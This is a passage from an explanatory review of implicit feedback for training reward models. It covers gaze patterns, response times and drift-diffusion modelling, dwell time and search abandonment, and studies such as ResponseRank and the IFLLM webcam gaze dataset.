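The first is that the last look should be more closely tied to the choice when a person likes both snacks a lot, because losing 70% of a high value makes more difference than losing 70% of a low one. For snacks rated 5 and 4, moving the eyes from left to right changes the drift from 3.8 to −2.5, a swing of 6.3. For snacks rated 2 and 1, it changes from 1.7 to −0.4, a swing of 2.1, although the difference in rating is the same. In the four datasets where the researchers could test this, the link either did not change reliably with the snacks' value or weakened as it rose.

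The attentional model's second prediction is that when people choose a snack they had rated lower, its lead in looking time should be larger than in ordinary choices. The model implies that they probably chose it because they happened to look at it a lot. Zylberberg and colleagues found no significant difference in any dataset. But the test depends on the ratings matching what people wanted when they chose. If someone rated a snack carelessly, or felt like something salty by the time she chose, a choice that seems to contradict her ratings may have matched what she wanted. The researchers acknowledge that such noise in the ratings could bring the attentional model closer to the data.

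They then built a rival model in which evidence adds up regardless of where the person looks, so gaze plays no part in the decision. When the evidence reaches a threshold, she silently decides, and her eyes turn to the chosen snack about 0.35 seconds later on average. Pressing the key usually takes longer, so she tends to look at the chosen snack before she presses. On some trials she presses the key sooner, and her last look before the press is at the snack she rejected.

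This model explains the gaze cascade without a gradual change of mind. The eyes jump to the chosen snack once per trial, but the timing varies. The jump might come 0.5 seconds before the key press on one trial and 0.1 seconds before it on another. Averaged over many trials, the jumps look like a smooth drift. The researchers fitted the model only to choices and response times, and it still reproduced the cascade, the tendency to choose the last snack looked at, and both results that had gone against the attentional model. It also implies that gaze should keep moving to the chosen snack just after the key press, which it did for most participants. However, the rejected snack usually vanishes from the screen at that moment, and people may look to the chosen one because they expect this.

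When researchers ask people to pick the snack they don't want, people look more at the one they like less. The rival post-decision model, in which people look at whatever they are about to select, also offers a simple explanation for this result. If we equated looking with liking, a shopper clearing unwanted items from her basket would appear to prefer the items she is removing.

The rival model leaves some of the link between gaze and choice unexplained. The lead in looking time predicts choices more strongly in the data than in the model. When people took two or three looks in total before choosing, a longer first look made them more likely to choose the snack they had looked at first. In the model, the length of the first look should make no difference on those trials, because the decision comes later. The model also needs a rather long delay between the decision and the eye movement that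 follows it. In monkeys reporting simple visual decisions by moving their eyes, that delay is about 0.1 seconds. However, the model's main predictions hold for a range of delays.

Zylberberg and colleagues tested a model that combines the two accounts, so that looking affects the decision and the decision then directs the eyes. It still predicted too large a lead in looking time when people chose against their ratings. The researchers conclude that gaze before a key press probably reflects both the decision and its aftermath. No model they tested explains all the data, and none shows how much of a particular look reflects each.

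### Choosing between AI-generated images

Snack choices are quite different from the comparisons that developers use to train reward models. Papadopoulos, Navaneethan and colleagues (2026) studied a much more similar task in *Gaze Patterns Predict Preference and Confidence in Pairwise AI Image Evaluation*. Each of their 30 participants saw 60 text prompts, each with two AI-generated images side by side, and pressed an arrow key to choose one. They then rated their confidence as low, medium or high. The 1,800 choices took an average of 11 seconds each. The researchers left out images with severe flaws, so most choices depended on fairly subtle differences.

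The gaze cascade appeared again. People divided their looking evenly between the images until about a second before the key press, then looked increasingly at the one they chose, which got about 80% of their gaze at the end. The researchers trained simple statistical models to predict each choice from gaze and tested them on people whose data they had not used for training. The location of the last fixation alone predicted 76% of choices. A model that added all the other gaze measures did no better, at 75%. The location of the first fixation did not help predict choices.

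Without the last fixation, the remaining measures predicted about 68% of choices (95% confidence interval 61% to 74%). On average, people looked at the chosen image for 2.30 seconds and the other for 2.13, and made about one more fixation on the chosen image (10.7 against 9.7). These differences are statistically strong because they were highly consistent from person to person, but a difference of 0.17 seconds doesn't predict any single choice well.

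Papadopoulos and colleagues take the 68% as a sign that gaze favors the chosen image throughout the trial. But total looking time still includes the last second, even when the location of the last fixation is removed. If the chosen image's share of looking rises steadily from 50% to 80% over that second, it averages 65%. That alone could give the chosen image a lead of up to 0.3 seconds, more than the whole difference they found. A better test would discard the final second or two and try to predict the choice from the rest.

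The study's results on confidence may be more useful. People switched between the images 0.38 times a second when their confidence was low and 0.31 times when it was high. The researchers tried to separate high-confidence choices from the rest, leaving out one participant who was almost always confident.

| What the model used | Correct predictions of confidence |
|---|---|
| Number of switches between images | 66% |
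| All gaze measures | 62% |
| Response time | 58% |
| Always guessing the more common answer | 55% |

Switching beat response time by eight points here, but its advantage was smaller on another measure. A model using switching had a 70% chance of ranking a randomly chosen confident trial above a randomly chosen uncertain one, compared with 66% for response time. The size of the gaze cascade did not differ reliably with confidence, which fits the idea that people look at the chosen image once they have decided, however hard the decision was.

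### What a late signal is worth

If both images are beforehand equally likely to be chosen, a prediction from the last look that is right 76% of the time corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 0.76 / 0.24, or about 3.2. The person then presses a key to choose an image. Once a system has recorded that key press, the last look adds almost nothing about which image she prefers, because both reflect the same decision.

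The figure is also hard to achieve before the key press. Researchers can identify the last fixation because they know when the trial ended. Participants made about 20 fixations on the images in each trial, and software running live can't identify the last one as it happens. If it acts on every fixation, its predictions will be near chance for most of the trial.

A signal that arrives half a second before the choice can still help a machine that benefits from starting early, such as a robot arm that can begin to move and correct itself later. It does little for a developer collecting preference data, who can wait for the click. Gaze is more appealing as evidence about people who never click, such as someone who looks at two images and closes the page. But that person may not have decided anything, and the accuracy figures from the image study do not carry over to her because every participant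 in it had to choose.

Suppose a developer trained a reward model on gaze labels that were right 68% of the time. If 90% of people prefer image A to image B, the labels would favor A in only about 64% of cases (0.9 × 0.68 + 0.1 × 0.32). Under the logistic choice rule, the difference in score between the images would shrink from 2.2 to 0.6. More data would partly compensate for this if the errors were random. It would not help if people looked at whatever was novel or on the left, because the reward model would learn to score those images highly. Papadopoulos and colleagues call training on gaze without explicit labels premature.

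The researchers think it more practical to use gaze switching to judge how much weight each explicit choice deserves. A click doesn't show whether the person was sure, but gaze could help indicate that. Developers could give doubtful choices less weight in training, drop them, or send them to a second annotator. Dropping them is risky because, at 66% accuracy, software would misjudge about one choice in three. A reward model can also learn from close calls that two images are about equally good. The researchers did not train a reward model to test whether any of this helps. They also used people's own confidence ratings as the correct answer, so the study can't show that gaze is better than asking people how sure they are, which took one extra key press.

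### Gaze on written answers

Most preference data for language models consists of judgments about text, and several groups have tried to add gaze to it. Papadopoulos and colleagues describe two 2025 projects by Lopez-Cardona and others. GazeReward adds gaze measures to a reward model, using synthetic gaze generated by software instead of recorded from readers. OASST-ETC is a collection of eye movements recorded while people read and evaluated language model answers one after another.

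Synthetic gaze is easy to generate, and it might help a reward model identify the parts of an answer that readers tend to dwell on. But if software predicts the gaze from the text alone, the prediction is the same for two people who disagree about the answer, so it can reflect how people read in general but not what a particular person prefers. It is also not an implicit signal in the sense used here, since nobody's behavior produced it for that answer.

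The recordings in OASST-ETC come from the people who judged the answers, but those people saw one answer at a time, so they could not look back and forth between two. In the image study, this switching was the best guide to confidence. Showing answers side by side, as Chang and colleagues did in their webcam study, makes switching possible. Switching may still mean something different with text, because a reader who has to check a date in the other answer will look across even if she is sure which one she prefers.

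## Using hesitation and response time to gauge strength of preference

A click records which option a person chose, but not how strongly she preferred it. Response time may help to show this, because people tend to choose quickly when one option is clearly better for them and slowly when two options are close. A slow choice can therefore be a sign of near-indifference. Response time is also much easier to collect than gaze, since a website only has to log when the options appeared and when she clicked.

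*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim et al., 2025) gives two reasons to measure the strength of a preference as well as its direction. First, the choice between a safe action and a risky one depends on whether the person wants the good outcome enough to justify the risk. Second, strength can reveal preferences that nobody stated. For example, someone who strongly prefers A to C, but only slightly prefers A to B, presumably prefers B to C.

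### From evidence to choices and times

The drift-diffusion model explains why stronger preferences should produce faster choices. In its simplest form, a person choosing between options A and B accumulates noisy evidence, and the running total drifts towards the better option at a constant rate r. This rate is the difference in value between the options, regardless of where the person looks. The person picks A when the total reaches +a and B when it reaches −a. A cautious person has a high threshold a and so needs a lot of evidence before deciding.

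If the noise has a variance of 1 per second, the model gives

P(chooses A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−2ar))

mean decision time = a · tanh(ar) / r

where tanh is the hyperbolic tangent, which climbs from 0 towards 1 as its input grows. If r is 0, the mean time is a².

The choice formula comes from comparing each path the evidence can take with its mirror image, in which every rise and fall is reversed. A path that ends at +a is e^(2ar) times as probable as its mirror image, which ends at −a, so the odds of choosing A are e^(2ar) to 1. When a = 1/2, this is the logistic choice rule from the first section.

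To get the time formula, let Y be +1 if she chooses A and −1 if she chooses B, and let T be her decision time. The average of Y, written E[Y], is the probability of A minus the probability of B, which works out as tanh(ar). At the moment of decision the evidence stands at a times Y, so on average it stands at a · tanh(ar). The noise averages out to zero, so this must equal the drift rate multiplied by the mean time:

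r · E[T] = a · E[Y]

Dividing by r gives the formula for the mean time. With a = 1, the same equation gives

r = E[Y] / E[T]

The strength of her preference is thus how consistently she chooses, divided by how long she takes.

| Strength r (with a = 1) | Chance of choosing A | Mean decision time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.731 | 0.92 |
| 1 | 0.881 | 0.76 |
| 2 | 0.982 | 0.48 |
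| 3 | 0.998 | 0.33 |

When preferences are weak, choices are more informative than response times. Between r = 0 and r = 0.5, the chance of choosing A rises by 23 percentage points, while the mean response time falls by only 8%. Response times become more informative when preferences are strong. From r = 2 to r = 3, the chance of choosing A barely changes, but the mean response time falls by almost a third.

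Suppose a person sees the same pair 50 times and picks A every time. That would happen about 40% of the time if r were 2 and 88% of the time if r were 3, a likelihood ratio of only 2.2 in favor of the stronger preference. Her average response time would usually be within about 0.05 seconds of its true value. The expected response times for the two strengths differ by 0.15 seconds, so response time would distinguish them fairly well.

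A recorded response time includes the time a person spends deciding and the time they need to take in the options and press a key, which psychologists call non-decision time. Non-decision time is typically around half a second when the options are pictures of snacks, but when they are two long chatbot answers, reading could account for nearly all of the recorded time.

### Training on choices and times together

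*Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) applies the ratio to preference bandits, which are programs that repeatedly choose a pair of options to show someone and try to find her favorite within a time limit. Its example is an online shop whose visitors skip almost every product. A quick skip suggests a stronger dislike than a slow one, a difference that the skips alone don't reveal. The method divides a person's average choice on each pair by her average response time, then fits a linear model to the ratios.

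The researchers fitted the drift-diffusion model to each person's choices and response times from three food experiments with 42, 31 and 39 people, one of them the snack study by Krajbich and colleagues. They then used the fitted models to simulate the responses that the bandit program learned from. In all three experiments, the program picked the wrong favorite less often when it used response times as well as choices than when it used choices alone. Another choices-only program, which concentrated on close pairs because choices are most informative there, did worse than both, partly because people take longest on close pairs, which uses up the budget. The program that used response times did about as well when the researchers left the non-decision time in. Because the simulated people followed the model exactly, these results show how much response times could help if real people follow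 it too.

A reward model for a chatbot rarely sees the same pair twice, so there is no average time to divide by. Software has to estimate one, and any error passes straight into the estimated strength. Suppose r is 2, so the mean time is 0.48, and the software overestimates that time by 20%. Dividing by it gives a strength of 1.67. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, designed a loss (the measure of error that training reduces) that cancels most of this mistake. For each choice, the loss is

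(Y − (T − t) · r₀ − r · t)²

Here T is the recorded time, t is the estimated mean time, r₀ is a rough first estimate of the strength from choices alone, and r is the value that training adjusts. If r₀ is correct, the terms that contain t cancel at the true r, so an error in t does not affect the estimate. If r₀ is 10% too low in the example above, the final estimate is 1.97. The remaining error is roughly the product of the errors in r₀ and t, so it is very small when both are small.

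Training with this loss beat training on choices alone for linear reward functions, small neural networks and images from Pick-a-Pic, a dataset of people's preferences between AI-generated pictures. But Sawarni and colleagues simulated every response time instead of measuring how long people took. Even for Pick-a-Pic, they generated both the choices and the times from an existing reward model's scores.

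There is some evidence that measured response times improve predictions of people's choices. *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* (Echenique, Fallah and Jordan, 2025) reanalyzed an experiment in which people chose between a smaller reward today and a larger one later. Its method, fitted to 100 choices from each participant, predicted 40 other choices by the same person with an average error rate of 6%, which was better than a model trained only on choices. Including response times also changed the estimated preferences, making participants look more patient.

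Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, wanted a model that could adapt to a new person from a few of their choices, without retraining. They proved that a simplified transformer, the type of network behind language models, can't do this correctly for every new person from choices alone, however many examples it gets. Adding response times removes this limitation if the drift-diffusion model holds and the times are averages over many people with the same preferences.

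In simulations with GPT-2, a small, old language model, response times raised accuracy from 69% to 88% on people unlike those in the training data, but lowered it slightly, from 93% to 91%, on people like those in the training data. The researchers then used real choices and response times from the 42 people in one of the food experiments, who had chosen between gambles on snacks. Given 16 examples from an unfamiliar group of people, GPT-2 predicted 63.1% of their choices correctly without response times and 70.5% with them. With only four examples, the gain was about two percentage points. This is the most encouraging result with human response times, but it comes from a small laboratory study of choices that take seconds. Sun and colleagues note that response times may be hard to collect reliably in practice.

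### When people differ or the noise is unknown

Developers usually pool choices from many anonymous annotators, which can hide a strongly held minority view. Suppose 75% of people mildly prefer answer A (r = 0.5) and 25% strongly prefer answer B (r = −3). A wins about 55% of the choices, but the average preference strength is −0.375, which favors B. Dividing the average choice by the average response time gives +0.13, which still wrongly favors A, because the formula holds only for people who share the same r.

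*Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) derives a weight for each choice based on how long it took, and proves that the weighted choices average out to the true average strength of preference, even if each person chooses only once. The proof assumes that everyone has the same threshold a. If thresholds differ, someone who clicks quickly out of carelessness could be counted as having a strong preference. Averaging strength of preference is also a moral choice, since it lets a passionate minority outvote a lukewarm majority.

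The researchers tested the method on real response times from 98 people in the same experiment, which involved choosing between immediate and delayed rewards. They compared its estimates with the average of preferences fitted separately to each person, using a similarity score where 1 is a perfect match. With 5,000 choices, the method scored about 0.998, while a model that used only choices leveled off at 0.993 to 0.994. The advantage was consistent, but this dataset left little room for improvement.

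All these methods depend on assumptions about the noise in people's choices. *Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2018) examines what response times can reveal without such assumptions. A person who picks A over B in 60 of 100 trials may still like B better on average, because she may slightly prefer A on those 60 occasions and strongly prefer B on the other 40.

When a person chooses repeatedly between A and B, her response times can help show which she prefers. If she chose A more often than B within every time limit, however short, she likes A better on average, however the noise in her choices is distributed. If she chose B 25 times in under a second and A only 10 times, the test is inconclusive, even if she chose A more often overall. The test assumes that stronger preferences lead to faster choices, but it doesn't need a formula that connects the two.

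Alós-Ferrer and colleagues show that data from a standard drift-diffusion model always pass the test, which follows from the mirror-image argument. A path and its reflection take equally long, so choices of A and B have the same spread of times, and the more frequent choice leads at every time limit. If the noise is symmetric, response times also reveal preferences between pairs that the person never compared. If the noise has the same shape for every pair, response times can also be used to predict how often the person would choose each option. Real behavior doesn't always fit the standard model. Echenique and colleagues point out that people's errors on hard tasks are often faster than their correct answers, and modelers then have to let the starting point of the evidence vary.

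### Response times from real annotators

Kaufmann and colleagues designed ResponseRank, a method for training reward models, to assume only that faster choices reflect stronger preferences within a group of similar comparisons, such as those by one annotator. If an annotator makes three choices in 1.2, 1.7 and 2.3 seconds, ResponseRank trains the reward model to give the fastest comparison the largest gap in score between the chosen and rejected answers, and the slowest the smallest. Only the order matters, so a long break during one comparison moves it to the bottom of the ranking, but the length of the break has no further effect.

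The method treats the ranking as a series of picks. If the three gaps in score are s₁, s₂ and s₃, the probability that the fastest comparison comes first is

e^s₁ / (e^s₁ + e^s₂ + e^s₃ + 1)

The 1 stands for an imaginary comparison that has a gap of zero and always comes last. Including it pushes the real gaps above zero, so the chosen answer scores higher than the rejected one. If a group has only one comparison, the formula reduces to the usual Bradley-Terry rule for reward models.

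With simulated response times, ResponseRank needed 61 to 83% as much data to match a model trained on choices alone, depending on how the researchers generated the choices. Ranking times within groups was essential. In one test, the drift-diffusion model simulated 50 comparisons by annotators who worked at different speeds. Training on choices alone gave 76.3% accuracy on new pairs. Adding times ranked within each group raised this to 77.7%, but ranking everyone's times together lowered it to 69.9%.

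The researchers then used MultiPref, a dataset in which 227 crowdworkers compared pairs of chatbot answers, with four judgments per pair. Response times did not help, even when grouped by annotator and text length, but agreement among the four annotators did. When ResponseRank treated unanimous pairs as stronger preferences than split ones, the reward model's score on RewardBench 2, a separate test of reward models, rose by 3.0 percentage points.

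Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that the MultiPref form is the cause. Annotators also had to say how strong their preference was, judge helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness separately, and justify their answers. The recorded time may include all of this, which could hide the link between decision time and preference strength. Suppose differences in preference strength make decision times vary by about 2 seconds, while the time spent on the extra questions varies by about 30 seconds. If one comparison had a longer recorded time than another, the chance that its decision also took longer would be only about 52%. If annotators write more when they feel strongly, strong preferences could even have longer recorded times than weak ones.

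Other results in the paper suggest that the form is only part of the explanation. Annotators also stated whether their preference was clear or slight, and filling in the form can't distort that answer the way it distorts response time. Yet ranking by stated strength improved the benchmark score by only 0.6 points, which could easily be due to chance. If stated strength adds so little, even an undistorted response time might not add much. The comparison is imperfect because the scale had only two levels and annotators used them unevenly.

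We can infer little about timing from the success of agreement, because four judgments contain more information than one. A split vote can also mean that the recorded label is wrong or that people have different tastes, even if each of them feels strongly.

In the study of AI-generated images in the previous section, participants only had to press a key to choose, but response time was still a weak guide to their confidence. A simpler form would therefore probably recover some of the signal, but the signal would still be weak. Developers could easily check this by logging the time of the choice separately from the rest of the form.

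### Hesitation outside forced choices

In an experiment, the researcher knows the two options and when they appeared. In everyday life, an observer may not be able to see the options a person is hesitating over, and often can't tell when her decision began. The observer then can't estimate r or supply T in the formulas above, and has to interpret hesitation in other ways.

A halted reach is the most visible kind of hesitation. In *Did you see it hesitate?*, Moon, Parker and colleagues (2011) recorded people's arm movements as they reached for something and pulled back, some with hesitation and some without. They replayed the movements on a robot arm and asked 86 survey respondents whether the arm was hesitating. Moon reports in the thesis *What should a robot do?* that people can recognize hesitation in such movements, so a halted reach has a characteristic shape that software could in principle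 detect.

These studies concern conflicts in which two parties want the same object, and people use a halted reach to settle who goes first. *Design of Hesitation Gestures for Nonverbal Human-Robot Negotiation of Conflicts* describes software that gives robots similar movements for the same purpose. A woman at a kitchen table may stop reaching for a mug out of politeness because a robot's arm is heading for it too. She could still want the mug badly, so her pause doesn't show that she is nearly indifferent to it.

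Deleted text gives more detail than a pause because it shows what the person considered. Suppose someone types "make it shorter and less cheerful", deletes the last three words and sends the rest. She may have decided the tone was fine, or she may dislike it but have thought two requests were too many. Someone else might pause for a minute before sending because he is checking his spelling. Kaufmann and colleagues mention hesitation as a possible signal of preference strength in recommender systems, but did not test it.

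Facial reactions at least follow a definite event. In *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020) filmed people's faces as they watched a computer-controlled agent perform a task imperfectly. The researchers trained a neural network to estimate from these reactions how good or bad each event was for the task. The network could rank events from recordings, improve the agent's behavior from live reactions and evaluate the movements of a robot arm in a different task.

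The participants in that study were watching the agent, so they had less reason than people busy with their own work to frown at something else. *Exploring Implicit Human Responses to Robot Mistakes* (2016) studied people teaching a robot by demonstration, who smiled or nodded when it got something right and frowned or looked away when it went wrong. But some people were much more expressive than others, and some reactions did not match the robot's performance. For example, a person might laugh at a mistake, which software could easily take for approval. *REACT* (2024), which provides two datasets of reactions to robots, found early evidence that the history of the interaction also matters. A blank face after a robot's fifth failure may mean the person has given up on it, though the same face at the start would mean very little.

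### Other reasons for a pause

Even when someone faces a clear choice, they may respond slowly for reasons other than being nearly indifferent between the options. The table lists five of these reasons and how each is affected when software compares a person's response times only with their own other response times.

| Cause | Example | Effect of ranking times within one person |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | One answer is three pages long | Removes differences in reading speed, but not in length |
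| Caution | She double-checks everything | Removes it if she is equally careful throughout |
| Distraction | Her phone rings | Doesn't remove it, but limits the damage from one very long time |
| Impairment | A tremor slows every click | Removes steady slowing, but not fatigue or symptoms that come and go |
| Surprise | An answer says something bizarre | Doesn't remove it |

Surprise is especially hard to account for because it can slow a response even when the preference is very strong. A person who stares in disbelief at a terrible answer before rejecting it will look undecided if response time is the only measure. Kaufmann and colleagues grouped comparisons by text length, which partly controls for differences in reading time.

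Fast answers are also ambiguous. For *Learning Preferences and User Engagement Using Choice and Time Data*, Wang and Zaman (2016) ran polls in which people chose between pairs of films, mathematicians and other familiar items. As expected, people chose quickly when they had a clear preference. Students took about two seconds to choose between Gauss and the lesser-known l'Hôpital, and picked Gauss 89% of the time. They took 4.5 seconds to choose between *Titanic* and *The Godfather*, which split them more evenly.

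The 42 students took the polls under supervision, while 164 online workers took them alone. The online workers spent 2.1 seconds per choice and the students 3.2, but the online workers' choices were closer to random. On average, the less popular item of a pair got 30% of their votes and 21% of the students' votes. The online workers' response times were also less closely related to how evenly they split on a pair. Wang and Zaman conclude that the online workers were less engaged, although the two groups may also have had different tastes. Li and colleagues warn that crowdworkers' attention varies too much for their response times to be fully reliable.

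In the drift-diffusion model, a careless person has a low decision threshold (a), so she can decide quickly even when her preference (r) is moderate. With a = 0.5 and r = 1, she takes 0.23 seconds on average, while a careful person with a very strong preference (a = 1, r = 3) takes 0.33 seconds. One fast click can't distinguish them, but a series of choices can, because the careless person picks the option she likes less 27% of the time and the careful person almost never does.

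Ranking within one person also avoids this mistake, as long as that person is equally careless throughout. Suppose Ana makes three choices in 2, 3 and 5 seconds, and Ben makes the same choices in 6, 9 and 15. In a shared ranking, Ana's weakest preference would look stronger than Ben's strongest. In separate rankings their answers look the same, which is right if Ben is just slower at everything. If he is slow because he can hardly tell the options apart, separate rankings hide that he cares less than Ana does.

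## Interpreting reading time, scrolling and abandonment

A response time ends with a choice, but when someone reads a web page and leaves, the system may record only how long they stayed. Websites can collect this reading time, which search engineers call dwell time, for every visitor at almost no cost. Search engines and recommender systems have long treated a longer stay as a sign of interest.

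### Early evidence for and against reading time

The idea of inferring readers' interests from their behavior came from attempts to filter news. Early services asked readers to list their interests as keywords. *Learning Personal Preferences on Online Newspaper Articles from User Behaviors* points out that such lists go out of date, because people want earthquake news just after an earthquake and then gradually lose interest. *Modeling Information Content Using Observable Behavior* (Oard and Kim, 2001) describes a 1993 system for Usenet, a network of online discussion groups, that instead recorded whether people read, saved or replied to each message.

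In 1994, Morita and Shinoda followed eight Usenet readers for six weeks and found that they spent longer on messages that interested them. In a later experiment, more than 80 people used a browser that recorded their behavior and asked them to rate pages. The time they spent on a page and the amount they scrolled were strongly correlated with their interest in it, but their mouse clicks were not. In 2013, Yin and colleagues applied the idea to recommender systems, counting a long stay on a social media post as a "pseudo vote" for it.

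The best-known evidence against treating reading time as a sign of usefulness comes from *Display Time as Implicit Feedback* (Kelly and Belkin, 2004). The researchers gave seven PhD students laptops and logged everything the students did on them for 14 weeks. Every week, the students noted which task each of a selection of the pages they had viewed was for, and rated the page's usefulness on a seven-point scale. For six of the seven, reading time had no reliable relationship with usefulness. The seventh kept pages rated 6 or 7 open longer than pages rated 1. Reading time did vary with the task for five of the students. One kept news pages open longer than shopping pages, and another kept news pages open longer than pages about jobs.

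Seven people are too few to show that reading time is useless. The students also rated most pages as fairly useful (their average ratings ranged from 4.6 to 6.1), which left few bad pages for comparison. But the results are a good reason to doubt any rule that uses the same reading-time threshold for every person and task. In *A Study on the Effects of Personalization and Task Information*, White and Kelly (2006) later found that adjusting the threshold to the task made a search system better at finding relevant documents, but adjusting it to the person made it worse.

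Kelly and Belkin's logging software sometimes crashed, so they tried to fill the gaps with times from a proxy server, a computer that passed on the students' page requests. They had both measurements for 2,776 pages, and the correlation between the two was 0.01. The logger counted only the time a page was in the active window. The server recorded only requests, so if a student opened a page and then wrote an essay for an hour before opening another, that hour would count as reading time. Many search engines also calculate reading time from requests.

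### The 30-second rule

People often click on a search result because it is at the top or has a misleading caption. To filter out such clicks, engineers commonly count a click as satisfied only if the person stays on the page for at least 30 seconds. *Modeling Dwell Time to Predict Click-level Satisfaction* (Kim, Hassan and colleagues, 2014) traces this rule to *Evaluating Implicit Measures to Improve Web Search* (Fox, Karnawat and colleagues, 2005), which compared people's behavior as they searched with the satisfaction they reported at the time.

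Kim and colleagues give two examples where the rule fails. Someone who searched for "abdominal aortic aneurysm" spent 55 seconds on a difficult medical page that did not satisfy them. Someone looking for a side dish to go with chicken parmesan was satisfied after 19 seconds.

To measure how often reading time misleads, the researchers took clicks from the logs of a large search engine and asked assessors whether each had satisfied the searcher. The assessors thought 83% had. The researchers then selected equal numbers of satisfied and dissatisfied clicks, so that guessing would be right half the time. A classifier that used only reading time, and could learn any threshold, was right 57% of the time.

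A "satisfied" label from the classifier is very weak evidence that a click satisfied the user. The classifier gave that label to 52% of the satisfied clicks but also to 38% of the dissatisfied ones, a likelihood ratio of only 1.4. In ordinary traffic, where 83% of clicks satisfy, the label would raise the probability of satisfaction to 87%.

One reason is that people need time to discover that a page is unhelpful. In a larger set of 104,000 clicks, Kim and colleagues counted a click as dissatisfied if the person then reworded the search. Dissatisfied visits were mostly very short on pages that were easy to read, but most often lasted over 50 seconds on the most difficult pages. The 30-second rule would therefore count many of these longer visits as successes.

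Satisfied visits became more common than dissatisfied ones only after about 160 seconds on easy pages and more than 200 on difficult ones. The sample again had equal numbers of both, so for easy pages 160 seconds is where the likelihood ratio passes 1, and a visit of that length is no evidence either way. It doesn't follow that someone who leaves an easy page after two minutes is probably dissatisfied.

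Comparing a visit with what is normal for that kind of page helps predict whether the user was satisfied. A classifier that used the topic, reading level and type of search, but no reading time, was right 74% of the time. Adding reading time in seconds made no significant difference. Adding features based on typical satisfied and dissatisfied visits to similar pages raised accuracy to 81%. But some of those features depend only on properties of the page, such as its length and layout, so we can't tell how much of the improvement comes from reading time.

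Kim and colleagues cite Kelly and Belkin's 2004 study as showing that reading time correlates with relevance, but the study found roughly the opposite.

### Four reasons for leaving

Abandonment is even harder to interpret, because the person leaves without opening a page. Search engineers call a query abandoned if the person neither clicks on a result nor searches again, and for years they counted this as a failure. Li, Huffman and Tokuda (2009), in *Good Abandonment in Mobile and PC Internet Search*, pointed out that it can also be a success, and they called it good abandonment when the results page itself gave the person what she needed. For example, someone who searches for "1 USD in GBP" can read the exchange rate on the results page and has no need to click.

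The researchers, who worked at Google, sampled abandoned queries from the company's logs in the United States, Japan and China, and judged whether an ideal results page could have answered each one. In the United States, it could have answered 55% of phone queries and 32% of computer queries. The lowest figure was 19%, for computer queries in Japan. These figures are upper bounds on the share actually answered, because they include queries such as "taxi fare nyc from la guardia", for which Google's page did not show the fare. The researchers also checked the actual results pages, which on average had answered, or possibly answered, 70% of the answerable phone queries and 56% of the answerable computer queries. The data are from 2008, when web pages loaded slowly on phones and people had more reason to avoid opening them.

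Li and colleagues had to guess what people wanted from what they typed, and one of them gives an example of how easily they could guess wrong. While watching a basketball game, he searched for "iupui", the name of one of the teams. The researchers would have classified this as a search for the university's website, which a results page can't replace. But he only wanted to know what the letters stood for, and he found the answer on the results page.

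*Leaving So Soon?* (2012) asked people why they had abandoned searches, at the moment they left and in a later survey. Satisfaction was a common reason, but one in five abandonments was unrelated to satisfaction, so sorting abandonment into good and bad is too simple.

Suppose a woman searches on her phone for how long to roast a chicken and then does nothing more. She may have seen the answer on the results page and been satisfied. She may have given up in frustration, been interrupted by the doorbell, or finished elsewhere by asking her sister. The search log is the same in all four cases, but other observations can help to separate them:

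- **Satisfied:** the answer was on the part of the page she could see, and it stayed there long enough for her to read it. If it never appeared on her screen, we can rule this explanation out.
- **Frustrated:** she reworded the search several times before leaving, or scrolled a long way down and back up. With a chatbot, she may also have typed a complaint.
- **Interrupted:** she stopped in the middle of typing or scrolling, and later carried on from the same place.
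- **Finished elsewhere:** she switched to another app or website. A search engine usually can't observe this. Software on her phone could, but it would still miss the conversation with her sister.

Few things are easier to check than whether she repeats the search within a day. The invented figures below show what this check could reveal.

| Why she left | Probability beforehand | Chance she would repeat the search | Probability if she repeats it | Probability if she does not |
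|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfied | 40% | 2% | 5% | 47% |
| Frustrated | 30% | 30% | 54% | 25% |
| Interrupted | 10% | 60% | 36% | 5% |
| Finished elsewhere | 20% | 4% | 5% | 23% |

If the user repeats the search, she was almost certainly not satisfied the first time, though she may have been interrupted rather than frustrated. If she doesn't, the chance that she was satisfied rises only from 40% to 47%, because most frustrated people don't repeat the search either. A developer who treated every search without a repeat as a success would be wrong about half the time.

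Touch gestures can also help identify good abandonment. Williams, Kiselava and colleagues (2016), in *Detecting Good Abandonment in Mobile Search*, used them to do this on phones with 75% accuracy, significantly better than using only the query and the rest of the search session.

### When there is nothing to click

A search engine can compare abandonment with clicks, but a chatbot usually answers in full, and Chang and colleagues note that people seldom follow its links even when it provides them. Every chatbot conversation also ends with the person leaving. If she would leave in the end whether the last answer was excellent or useless, the likelihood ratio of leaving is 1, so her leaving is not evidence of how good the answer was. The timing of her departure or the messages before it may still be informative.

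Reading time is also harder to use. A long answer takes longer to read than a short one, regardless of quality, so a developer who rewarded reading time could end up with a chatbot that rambles. People also leave a chat window open while they do something else.

Chang and colleagues recorded gaze and mouse movements in the hope that these could replace clicks. Their dataset, IFLLM, was published in June 2026 and contains 1,336 tasks by 59 paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each worker picked a topic from a list of Wikipedia titles and calibrated software that estimates gaze from a webcam. The worker then asked at least three questions about the topic and had to spend at least 90 seconds on them.

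In 695 of the tasks, two language models answered side by side, and the worker had to choose the better answer before asking the next question. The other tasks showed one answer at a time, and the worker compared it with the previous one. About ten times a second, the website recorded the positions of the worker's gaze and mouse pointer, and which character of the text each was on.

The researchers turned these recordings into features, such as how far the person got into each answer, how long her gaze or pointer stayed in it, and how the two answers differed on these measures. They gave the 50 most useful features to a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees. Each tree applies a series of simple tests, such as whether the pointer spent longer in the left answer than in the right.

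This model reached the 64% accuracy mentioned in the first section, compared with about 55% for text alone and 50% for guessing. Text alone predicted poorly partly because the answers rarely contained obvious errors and the workers knew little about the topics. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a far more capable model than the ones the researchers trained, was right only 53% of the time when asked which answer was better.

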